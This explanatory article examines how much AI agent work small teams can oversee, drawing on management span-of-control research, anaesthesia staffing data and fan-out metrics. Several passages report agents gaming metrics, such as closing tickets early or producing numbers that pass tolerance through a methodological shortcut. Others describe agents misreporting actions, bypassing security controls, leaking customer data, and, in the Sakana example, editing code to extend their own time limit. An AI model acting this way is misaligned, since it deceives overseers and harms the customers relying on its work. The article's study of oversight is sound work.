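# Human oversight when small teams delegate most of their work to AI agents

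## What oversight capacity means and why team size matters

Human oversight of AI agents is the work of watching and judging what the agents do, so that people notice failures and act on them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a given goal without a person directing each step. It may read files, write and run code, answer a customer or change a database. Agents came into daily use during 2025 and 2026, and a small team can now direct agents that together work more hours than the team does. The team is still responsible for the result. Management research, the study of human factors in automation and AI research are all relevant to how much of the work the team can check and what happens to the rest.

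A hypothetical company of three founders sells booking software to restaurants. Its failures come from Reddit users' accounts of working with agents, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected. One founder runs a coding agent, another has handed customer support to an agent, and the third looks after a chat agent that takes reservations. They check what they can check quickly, which is the coding agent's summary and test results, a chart of how fast support tickets close, and a handful of chats each week. The coding agent reports that it has finished a change across fifteen files, but in one of them it has defined a function that nothing calls. The founders measure the support agent by speed, and it marks tickets as resolved before customers confirm that anything is fixed, so the chart improves. The reservation agent answers a question with other diners'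 names, booking times and party sizes. None of the founders has been obviously careless, but all of this reaches customers before anyone at the company has seen it.

### Delegation, oversight and control

The founders have delegated judgement as well as labour. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh point out that people have long delegated actions to devices such as airbags and sensors. Someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can drift from the person's intention at either step. A checker therefore has to ask both whether the actions ran without error and whether they were the right ones.

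*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and purpose, though policy writing often treats them as the same thing. Control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of policy and governance or happens after the event, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or changes the incentives for next time. The booking company exercises control when it uses a permission setting to keep the reservation agent out of other diners' records, and oversight when someone reads last week's chats and finds the leak.

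The line between oversight and control blurs when somebody watches an agent live, because watching prevents nothing unless the watcher can also stop the agent. Manheim and Homewood accept that any oversight meant to prevent failures needs control as well. They also allow that the same arrangement can be described either way. For example, a factory line with a human inspector at the end can be seen as an automated process with separate oversight, or as a single system that includes a person. The distinction is still useful for a small team because human checking takes time for every piece of work, while a permission setting, once written correctly, applies to every run.

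### From four conditions to a quantity

Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. In the agent systems Passi and Singh have observed, builders focus mostly on intervention and sometimes on control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

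These components determine whether a person can oversee an agent at all, but not how much agent work that person can oversee. Oversight capacity is the amount of agent work a team can check per week at a stated rate of catching errors, with the power to stop or reverse that work. Knowledge and observation determine how long a check takes and the detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that a checker catches. Control and timely intervention let the team stop or reverse the work. If the founders find the leaked reservations a week later, they have learned something, but the names have already been disclosed. An error that passes every check and takes effect is called an escaped error.

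Some arithmetic shows how the parts interact. Suppose that *n* people each spend *h* hours a week on checking, and that one check takes *t* hours and catches a share *d* of the errors. The team can then check *C* = *nh*/*t* pieces of work a week. If its agents produce *W* pieces, the team oversees a share *s* = *C*/*W* of them, up to a maximum of 1. If a fraction *p* of the pieces contain an error, and the team picks what to check at random, the number of escaped errors per week is

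*E* = *pW*(1 − *ds*).

In a hypothetical company, three founders each spend ten hours a week checking their agents' work. The agents produce 400 pieces a week, of which 20 contain errors. A careful check takes fifteen minutes and catches 80% of errors, so the founders can check 120 pieces, or 30%, and about 15 errors escape. If they instead spend four and a half minutes on each piece, they can look at all 400. Slightly fewer errors escape (14) if these quick checks catch 30% of them, and slightly more (16) if they catch 20%. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's promise that humans review everything unless it also states what share of errors the reviews catch.

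Manheim and Homewood distinguish between errors that a reviewer misses through an ordinary slip and errors that the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise. The single variable *d* covers both. Further review helps with slips but does not supply the missing understanding.

### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh divide the oversight of an agent into three stages. Steering happens before the run, when a person sets the agent's permissions and budget, supplies context and reviews the plan. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works. Post-hoc auditing reconstructs afterwards what it did. Manheim and Homewood would class most steering as control. The primer counts it as oversight, with some reason, because deciding how much an agent may do alone also determines what someone will later have to watch.

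Steering takes little time per run, but the person has to foresee what could go wrong. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, it set time limits on experiments. Some experiments ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Monitoring could catch such a move in time, but the person would have to follow a changing plan at the agent's speed. Auditing removes the time pressure, but the person still has a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, so auditing that one answer would take about half an hour of reading.

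The primer's fieldwork shows what such reading can reveal. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions, then reviews their outputs, traces and logs. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small LED and asked for their average speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speeds first, then averages across the flies. An agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the benchmark's tolerance, and the researchers at first considered it a success. When they reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong",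 and a checker who compared only the final numbers would have passed it.

Another task asked agents to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (foot on the ground) or swing. To check quickly whether such an analysis was on track, Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the tips of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should visibly rise and fall in opposition. But Ryo also described an error that the plot would not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Because the same quick check can be very good at catching one kind of error and nearly useless against another, a detection rate applies only to a particular check and a particular kind of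 error.

These cases come from a single laboratory and don't provide error rates. The researchers had also chosen tasks with known answers and set aside time to read logs. The founders of the booking company have neither advantage, so the fieldwork probably overstates how much a small commercial team would catch.

### What there is to catch

Mittal and colleagues examined the range of failures in a much larger collection, 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "agentic delegation failures," cases in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task. They excluded simple inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The remaining cases are misconduct in a broad sense, which an agent can commit while completing the job. The paper cites earlier research in which users regretted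 delegating after an agent overstepped its authority, even when they rated the final output a success.

A language model sorted the posts, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand. The model found 4,367 posts that reported failures. These posts contained 6,623 separate instances of failure, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of instances | Example |
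|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after progress has stopped |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports actions it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It yields to the user against the evidence |
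| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals data to people outside the session |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes the check and misses the point |

The shares describe what people post about, and Mittal and colleagues warn against reading them as frequencies. Reddit users choose what to report, and the sorting model, tuned to avoid false alarms, found only about two-thirds of the failures that human annotators identified. The misrepresentation group still matters a good deal for small teams, because a team short of time relies on the agent's reports of what it did. Reports of actions the agent never took alone make up 10.3% of all instances. Passi and Singh have a related worry about asking an agent to explain its own steps, since the explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

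Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users to learn how common the failures are. When asked to recall a failure without help, only 36 described a specific one. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the failure categories, so 14 to 17 people judged each category. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, five of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose information. The failures that participants rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice.

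That last result is about perception, since nobody tested whether the participants would have noticed. It also makes the low counts hard to interpret, because a person whose agent leaked data without a visible trace would truthfully answer that it had never happened. Mittal and colleagues suggest this when they observe that users can see flattery in the agent's replies but may not see a bypassed safeguard. If they are right, a team that judges its agents by the failures it remembers will be judging them by the harmless ones.

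### Whether teams are shrinking

Claims about tiny teams running large numbers of agents go further than the evidence on staffing supports. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, and the interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, ten had hired more, and two described someone losing a job to an eliminated position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most of the others came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed.

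Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census", and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the companies for range rather than to represent the economy. There is also evidence against shrinkage. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on transactions at more than 70,000 businesses, found that companies that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after adoption, though firms that are already growing may have more to spend on AI.

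"Shrinking teams" can refer to three different changes. First, a company may have fewer people, which lowers *n* in the formula above. If one of the three founders leaves, the share of work the others can check falls from 30% to 20%. Second, the same people may produce more work, which raises *W*. If headcount stays at three and the agents' output doubles, the share falls to 15%. Most of the interviews describe this second pattern. Third, one person may work alone. Anthropic has raised the possibility of "single-person startups" whose founders direct swarms of agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), but that is a forecast. A founder working alone also has no colleague to look at what they have missed, a loss the formula doesn't include.

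A Chinese-language account of the interviews, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), reports that six startups estimated they would need four times as many staff without AI, on average. At that ratio, three people do the work of twelve, and the other nine would have checked their own work as they did it. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester into one, so they lost a person who tested what someone else had built. Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's reviewer hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers there now finish a document in two minutes, while others take over ten. The account does not report how many errors either group catches, so it is unclear whether the company's oversight capacity has increased or decreased.

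### The argument from limited attention

The worry about small teams and agents can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight takes human attention.
2. Each person has a limited amount of attention to give.
3. Agent output per person is growing faster than people can stretch their attention.
4. Other checks do not make up the difference.

Therefore the share of agent work that people really oversee falls.

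Premise 1 holds almost by definition for human oversight, but the amount of attention can be small. In the passive oversight that Manheim and Homewood describe, a person steps in only when a detector flags an anomaly. Premise 2 is beyond dispute for hours. Premise 3 needs measurement, and the best-documented case, Anthropic, is extreme. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six times as many hours as employees.

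The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching a model's code changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the developers of a complex system often do not understand what a change will do, but tests or formal guarantees can check it. If they are right, the premise may be false for the booking company's code but still be true for its support desk, where nobody has written down what counts as a solved problem.

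Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only the share of work that people oversee, while customers are harmed by the errors that escape. If the founders' agents double their output, the number of escaped errors stays at about 15 a week as long as the error rate falls from 5% to roughly 2.2%. Better agents could achieve that, but the founders would still need a way to know that the rate had fallen and that the errors that disappeared were not mainly the mild and visible ones.

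## Span of control in human organisations

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one supervisor directs. Armies and companies have long had to choose a span, and writers on management have argued for about a century over whether there is a right one. Their reasoning is more useful here than their figures, which do not apply directly to AI agents, because it concerns what uses up a supervisor's attention.

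### Counting relationships

In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that most people can manage between three and six others. He described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave seventeen deputies direct access to him, and nearly died of overwork while delaying their work. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas quotes this account in *Relationship in Organization* (1937, first published in 1933) and tries to give Hamilton's rule of thumb a theoretical basis. He argues that managers underestimate their load because they count subordinates and overlook the relationships among them.

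If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Graicunas counts six relationships that Tom has to keep in mind. Two are direct relationships, one with each man. Two are group relationships, because dealing with Dick while Harry is present is different from dealing with Harry while Dick is present. The last two are cross relationships: what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, both of which affect any work they do together in Tom's absence.

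With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships and *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships. The total is

*R* = *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

Five subordinates give 5 × (16 + 4) = 100 relationships, six give 6 × (32 + 5) = 222, and twelve give 24,708. Going from four subordinates to five increases the number of relationships by 127%, from 44 to 100, but increases the team's working capacity by only 25% (Graicunas gives 20%, apparently a slip).

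The formula treats every possible relationship as real and weights them all equally. Graicunas saw no way to assign comparable weights and chose the most inclusive count as the safest. Counting each pair and each group only once gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates and probably only four. Neither count supports this limit without the further assumption that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. The formula gives exactly those numbers for four subordinates, so Graicunas assumed the limit instead of deriving it.

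The paper's exception for routine work is more helpful. Where subordinates' tasks are independent of one another, the cross and group relationships hardly matter, so one person can supervise many more people. Graicunas gives the example of a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

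The exception suggests that how hard it is to oversee ten agents depends on whether their work interacts. If the founders of the booking company run ten support agents on separate tickets, they add ten direct relationships and little else. Ten coding agents that edit the same program can break one another's work, and a founder who reviews each change separately may approve two that fail when combined.

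### The case against a fixed number

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, attacked the idea of a correct span in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). He complained that the accepted principles of administration, like proverbs, tend to come in contradictory pairs. One principle recommends narrow spans, and another, just as plausible, recommends that a matter pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. The two conflict because, in an organisation of any size, narrower spans mean more levels.

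Simon illustrates the conflict with two proposals for a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded with details such as clinic treatments. The proposal recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse to supervise the others. In the second, those posts already exist, but they delay approvals and take trained people away from nursing and inspection. This proposal recommends abolishing them and having nine people report to the health officer. Both proposals sound sensible, yet each recommends roughly the arrangement that the other criticises.

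A narrower span of control requires more supervisors and more layers of management. In *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, Meier and Bohte (2003) give the example of an organisation with 600 production workers, which needs 202 supervisors in five layers with a span of four, but only 150 in four layers with a span of five.

Simon granted that a manager with too many subordinates loses control over them. But he objected that advocates of narrow spans proposed limits of three, five or eleven without explaining how they had arrived at the number. Graicunas had offered an explanation, but it doesn't justify a particular number either.

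According to Meier and Bohte, Simon's critique was so damaging that researchers mostly abandoned the subject, although almost nobody had yet studied it empirically. One exception was Joan Woodward's study of more than 200 British industrial firms. The median chief executive had six direct subordinates. First-line supervisors in mass production had 50 on average, and some had as many as 90. Woodward grouped the firms by production method, from shipbuilders making single items to order, through assembly-line manufacturers, to chemical plants running continuously. The successful firms within each group had similar spans, which suggested that a firm does best with a span close to the average for its group.

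Meier and Bohte tested that suggestion on 678 Texas school districts, which all do the same job. Administrators supervised 13.8 teachers on average, with a range from 3 to 30.5. Span affected how well the districts performed, but not in the way Woodward had proposed. A typical span is therefore not necessarily a good one, even among organisations of the same kind.

The study also revived an older list of what determines a workable span. Luther Gulick, writing in 1937, thought that a manager could supervise more people if they did similar work, if the organisation was stable, and if everyone was in the same building. The last condition matters little for software, but the other two still apply. A founder who runs three different kinds of agent has to know three kinds of work, and an update to the underlying model can destabilise the organisation by changing how every agent behaves overnight.

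*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (Keren and Levhari, 1979) models the structure that minimises the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. In this model, the best spans widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy. The differences between levels shrink as speed becomes more important relative to wages, and disappear if wages do not count at all.

### Managing the exceptions

Under management by exception, workers deal with ordinary problems themselves and pass up only those they cannot solve, so a supervisor does not need to follow everything they do. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and managers specialise in rare ones.

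In a simple version, each worker meets one problem per period and solves it alone with probability *z*. Otherwise the worker asks the manager, who spends a fraction *h* of the period on each request. A team of *n* workers then takes up *nh*(1 − *z*) of the manager's time. The manager has one period to spend, so the largest possible span is

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

Suppose a request takes a fifth of the manager's period, so *h* = 0.2. If workers solve 75% of problems alone, each of them uses 5% of the manager's time on average, and the span is 20. If they solve 95%, each uses 1%, and the span is 100. The span grows fivefold because the share of problems workers can't solve alone falls from 25% to 5%.

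These figures are upper limits. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* models workers as arriving at random and waiting in line for their supervisor. A supervisor with no slack cannot catch up after a busy spell, so the line keeps growing. A supervisor who wants to answer within a reasonable time has to supervise fewer workers than the formula allows.

Management by exception looks well suited to AI agents because they can work alone and refer problems to a supervisor when they are stuck. As agents improve, *z* rises and the span widens quickly. But the formula counts only the problems that a worker recognises it cannot solve. If an agent does not detect an error, it does not refer the problem, so the error takes up none of the supervisor's time and does not reduce the calculated span.

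The table shows how much this matters for three hypothetical agents. The span is 1/(*ha*), where *a* is the share of problems the agent refers to its supervisor and *h* is again 0.2. In Garicano's model, *a* equals 1 − *z* because workers refer every problem they cannot solve.

| Agent | Solved correctly | Referred | Wrong and not referred | Calculated span | Silent errors per period at that span |
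|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| C | 75% | 5% | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The formula gives agent C five times the span of agent A only because C asks less often, even though C is no more capable. A supervisor who sees only the requests cannot tell C from B. Under the formula, an agent that never asked would have an unlimited span, however bad its work was.

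The supervisor can find silent errors only by checking work that nobody has flagged. If each such check takes 5% of a period, one agent of type B or C uses 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0575 of the supervisor's time, and the span falls from 100 to 17. Agent B makes no silent errors, but it needs the same checks as C until the supervisor has some other way of knowing that. The checks will still miss some of C's errors, and people are particularly likely to overlook rare ones.

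Human workers make silent errors too, and the formula ignores those as well. But there are reasons to expect the problem to be serious with AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, cites a series of studies in which AI models were overconfident even when factually wrong. It also warns that an agent's tendency to please and follow instructions may make it reluctant to challenge or reject a request, and compares this with aviation and medicine, where junior staff sometimes keep quiet about a senior colleague's mistake. An agent may therefore fail to raise a problem because it has not noticed it, or because it goes along with an instruction it had grounds to question.

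### Span and harm in the operating theatre

Anaesthesia is one of the few fields that have measured what happens to the people affected when a supervisor's span widens. In the most common American arrangement, one anaesthesiologist directs the care in several overlapping operations, while another clinician, such as a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee doctor, stays with each patient throughout and handles the routine care. The anaesthesiologist moves between rooms, so the arrangement resembles management by exception with very capable workers.

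*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), a study in *JAMA Surgery*, examined the records of 578,815 adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during the patient's surgery. They sorted the patients into four groups by this average and matched them statistically so that the groups had similar recorded features of patients, operations and hospitals. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication, including cardiac, respiratory and infectious ones.

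| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

A further 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered no other operation. Patients in the last row had a 14% higher rate of death or complications than those in the first. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in their odds ran from 9% to 21%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In absolute terms the difference is 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient harmed in every 145. The harm appears at spans well below Graicunas's limit of four or five. It also increases gradually, so there is no obvious number of operations at which a hospital should set a limit.

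The study was observational, so it cannot establish that wider coverage caused the harm. Matching can balance only the factors in the records. The figures would exaggerate the effect of span if hospitals stretch their anaesthesiologists on days when they are also short of other staff. They could also understate the effect if hospitals reserve the widest coverage for easier patients in ways the records miss. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthesiologist there, explains that colleagues have long thought covering four rooms possible but best kept for cases where it seems safe. He wants other researchers to replicate the result, and the university notes that it may not hold for all kinds of surgery.

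In May 2023, the journal published two letters about the study, both titled *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*, one by Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023) and the other by Niño, Raffán and Madrid (2023). The same issue included a response by Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023), *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome-Reply*.

One plausible mechanism is that two patients need the anaesthesiologist at the same moment and one has to wait, which becomes more likely with every room added. In a comment letter to the US health department, AANA, the American association of nurse anaesthetists, cites a 2012 study that found lapses in required supervision on 35% of days even when one anaesthesiologist covered two nurse anaesthetists. AANA has an interest in the question and was arguing against supervision requirements. Still, the figure fits a system in which the anaesthesiologist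 can manage the average load but not the peaks.

Intensive care provides less consistent evidence. The review *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* describes a 2015 French study in which mortality during a shift was twice as high when a doctor had more than 14 patients as when a doctor had fewer than 8. A 2017 British study also linked heavier loads to more deaths. A later study in Australia and New Zealand found no such link, and neither did a 2023 study of 29 units in ten US hospitals. The US researchers criticised the earlier work for weaknesses in its methods, such as averaging the ratios over long periods, which can hide the busy days when supervision is most likely to fail.

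Hospitals have seldom set patient-to-doctor ratios by asking how many patients a doctor can watch. Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch (2026) point out in *The intensive care unit balancing act* that the number of patients a specialist covers depends mainly on the number of beds in the unit, and that demand and severity of illness vary from day to day. Small teams could make the same mistake with agents, because starting another agent is easy and doesn't require anyone to decide who will check its work.

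### Span of control for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues apply span of control to AI agents but don't propose a number. They ask how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring too much or missing too many errors. The concern with errors distinguishes their question from fan-out, the number of agents that one person can keep usefully at work. They cite Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty (2005) to argue that the right span depends on the goal, and add that it also depends on the field and on how capable the supervisors and agents are. Critical tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine ones can do with less. Elsewhere in the paper, they stress how easy a task's result is to verify and whether it can be undone. Both should affect the span, because a supervisor has time to correct an email that an agent only drafts, but not one that it sends.

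A span of control for AI agents means little without the agents' error rate and the number of escaped errors that can be tolerated. Suppose a founder spends ten hours a week on fifteen-minute checks, which allows 40 checks, and catches 80% of the errors in the work checked. Each agent produces 20 pieces of work a week, and 5% of them contain an error. By the formula given earlier, *k* agents let through *k* − 1.6 errors a week on average, where *k* is at least two. The span is therefore two agents if the founder can tolerate one escaped error a week, and six if the founder can tolerate five. If the agents' error rate fell to 1%, the span would be six even with a tolerance of one escaped error a week.

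Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, approaches team size as a problem of incentives. A system designer chooses how many identical agents to use and how strongly to reward them, but cannot see what each one does. The designer sees only a combined measure of their output,

*y* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ + *ε*,

where *e*ᵢ is the effort of agent *i* and *ε* is random measurement error. Ray assumes that the variance of this error grows faster than the number of agents, since larger teams are harder to assess. The agents respond only to rewards and dislike uncertain ones, so a noisy measure makes it expensive to motivate them. A supervisor can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. In Ray's main interpretation the supervisor is itself an AI agent, which the designer must also reward.

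The best team size falls when the measure becomes noisier or when either the agents' effort or the supervisor's monitoring becomes more expensive. How much it falls depends on how fast the noise grows with team size. If the variance of the noise rises with the square of the number of agents, halving the cost of monitoring doubles the best team size. Ray also interprets the agents' dislike of risk as a preference for safety. A stronger preference leads to less monitoring, because the designer shrinks the team and a smaller team needs less supervision.

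Ray concludes that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents. In the case just described, profit is proportional to 1/(*c*³*k*), where *c* is now the cost of the agents' effort and *k* the cost of monitoring. Suppose one team has *c* = 1 and another *c* = 2, and one supervisor has *k* = 1 and another *k* = 2. Pairing the better supervisor with the better team gives a total of 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06, compared with 1/2 + 1/8, or about 0.63, for the opposite pairing. This is because a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile, and enlarging a team brings in more when its members are productive.

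This advice is hard to apply to human oversight, partly because Ray's supervisor is a machine and the paper doesn't test the model on real teams. The measurement error in the model also averages zero, so monitoring makes the measure more precise but never has to correct a misleading one. The founders of the booking company could count closed tickets perfectly and still not learn how many customers had been helped. The model also defines an agent's quality by how easily it can exert effort, so an agent that works easily but makes many silent errors would count as one of the best.

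If the aim is to miss fewer errors, the matching can reverse, with the better reviewer checking the worse agents. Suppose one group of agents makes two errors a week and another makes ten, and each group has one reviewer. One reviewer catches 80% of errors and the other catches 40%. With the better reviewer on the better agents, the two reviewers miss an average of 6.4 errors a week. If they swap places, they miss 3.2. The better agents should keep the better reviewer only if their few errors are much more harmful than the other group's or much harder to spot.

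## How many agents one person can supervise

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers developed a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one operator could run. A small team can estimate fan-out for its own AI agents from two durations that are fairly easy to record. The result is closer to an upper limit than to a safe number, because it doesn't account for errors.

### Neglect time and interaction time

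Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure from the way an operator's attention moves between robots. Neglect time, *N*, is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *I*, is how much attention it needs before the operator can leave it alone again. While one agent works alone, the operator has time to attend to *N*/*I* others. Counting the first agent as well gives

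*F* = *N*/*I* + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a founder's attention. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The founder spends 5 minutes with each of the five agents in turn and gets back to the first just as it finishes its 20 minutes of work.

Neglect time depends on the task as well as on the agent. *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall et al., 2005) describes how a robot's performance declines the longer its operator ignores it, and declines faster in complex surroundings. Neglect time is how long performance takes to fall below the lowest level that somebody has decided to accept. The same coding agent might therefore have a neglect time of an hour on a routine change and ten minutes on a complicated one.

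The schedule of five agents also assumes that the founder switches instantly and that no two agents need attention at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) dropped these assumptions in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people directing several drones. A drone may wait while the operator works out what is going on, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They added the total waiting time, *W*, to the divisor:

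*F* = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1.

If waiting and re-orienting take five minutes per interaction, the founder's fan-out falls from 5 to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what the drones were doing. The number still fell by 36% in a highly automated version that used management by exception.

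Putting all of *W* in the divisor is a rough approximation. *W* includes the time the operator spends re-orienting and the time a drone queues while the operator is busy with another one. Only re-orientation takes up additional operator time, but the formula counts both, so its estimate of how many agents one person can run is conservative.

Fan-out can overstate how many agents a person can supervise well, because it counts the agents a person keeps busy and not the errors that person catches. If the founder glances at each result for one minute instead of studying it for five, the first formula gives a fan-out of 21. If the founder adds a careful fifteen-minute check to the five minutes spent answering questions, interaction time rises to 20 minutes and fan-out drops to 2. A team that tries to maximise fan-out will therefore prefer the one-minute glance.

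Neglect time can mislead in the same way. A robot that drives into a wall has visibly stopped working acceptably, but a coding agent can go wrong after eight minutes and keep going until it finishes at minute 20. The founder then records a neglect time of 20 minutes and a fan-out of 5, when the true neglect time is eight minutes and the fan-out is 2.6 before accounting for any waiting.

### Developers with several coding agents

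Developers who run coding agents in parallel mostly run only a few at a time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation. Eight said they typically had three sessions open at once, and most worked with two to four. The most they had each run at once ranged from three to eight. One also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud, which fits Graicunas's point that supervision gets easier when tasks don't interact.

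The developers opened extra sessions while waiting for the first, using the agent's neglect time much as the robot researchers had imagined. All 14 reported drawbacks. One returned to a session and "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Agents' questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these signals most reliably. Sometimes they found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer.

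Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents would not change each other's output. One developer who had let agents work on the same code found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Several kept notes for each session, partly to remember where they had left off. One developer said they caught up by reading these notes and added, "I'm not looking at code."

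Long and colleagues identified five practices from the interviews: planning the work, isolating the agents from one another, logging what they do, observing their progress and deciding which agent needs attention. They built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to support these practices. Its planning screen warns when two tasks would change the same file. A logger keeps summaries of each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

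The researchers then tested the tool on 16 developers, who each worked for 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes without. They varied the order and used two small applications so that nobody did the same tasks twice. Each application came with six tickets, including two that required changes to the same file and two that had to be done in sequence. In the session without the tool, the developers used GitHub Copilot and could open as many agents as they liked.

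| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed attention (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and developers ran about one more agent at peak. Both gains were statistically significant, as was the improvement in noticing, but the differences in the last two rows were not. A trial with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement in control, so control may also have improved, though probably by much less than noticing. The tool seems to have reduced *W* by drawing attention to waiting agents. It did little to help developers judge an agent's work or change its course once they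 turned to it.

The trial also measured speed with most of the checking left out. Neither version required the developers to review code or merge changes. The researchers only lightly checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code, and they did not count the remaining errors. Fifteen of the 16 developers described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so more experienced developers with their own routines might gain less. However, six of the eight who used the tool first applied what they had learned from it in the second session, which probably made the measured gain too small.

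Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the tool. One of the other two worried about giving up control and reported "not thinking as hard" while using it. A tool that makes people comfortable adding a fourth agent may also lead them to accept knowing less about the first three.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

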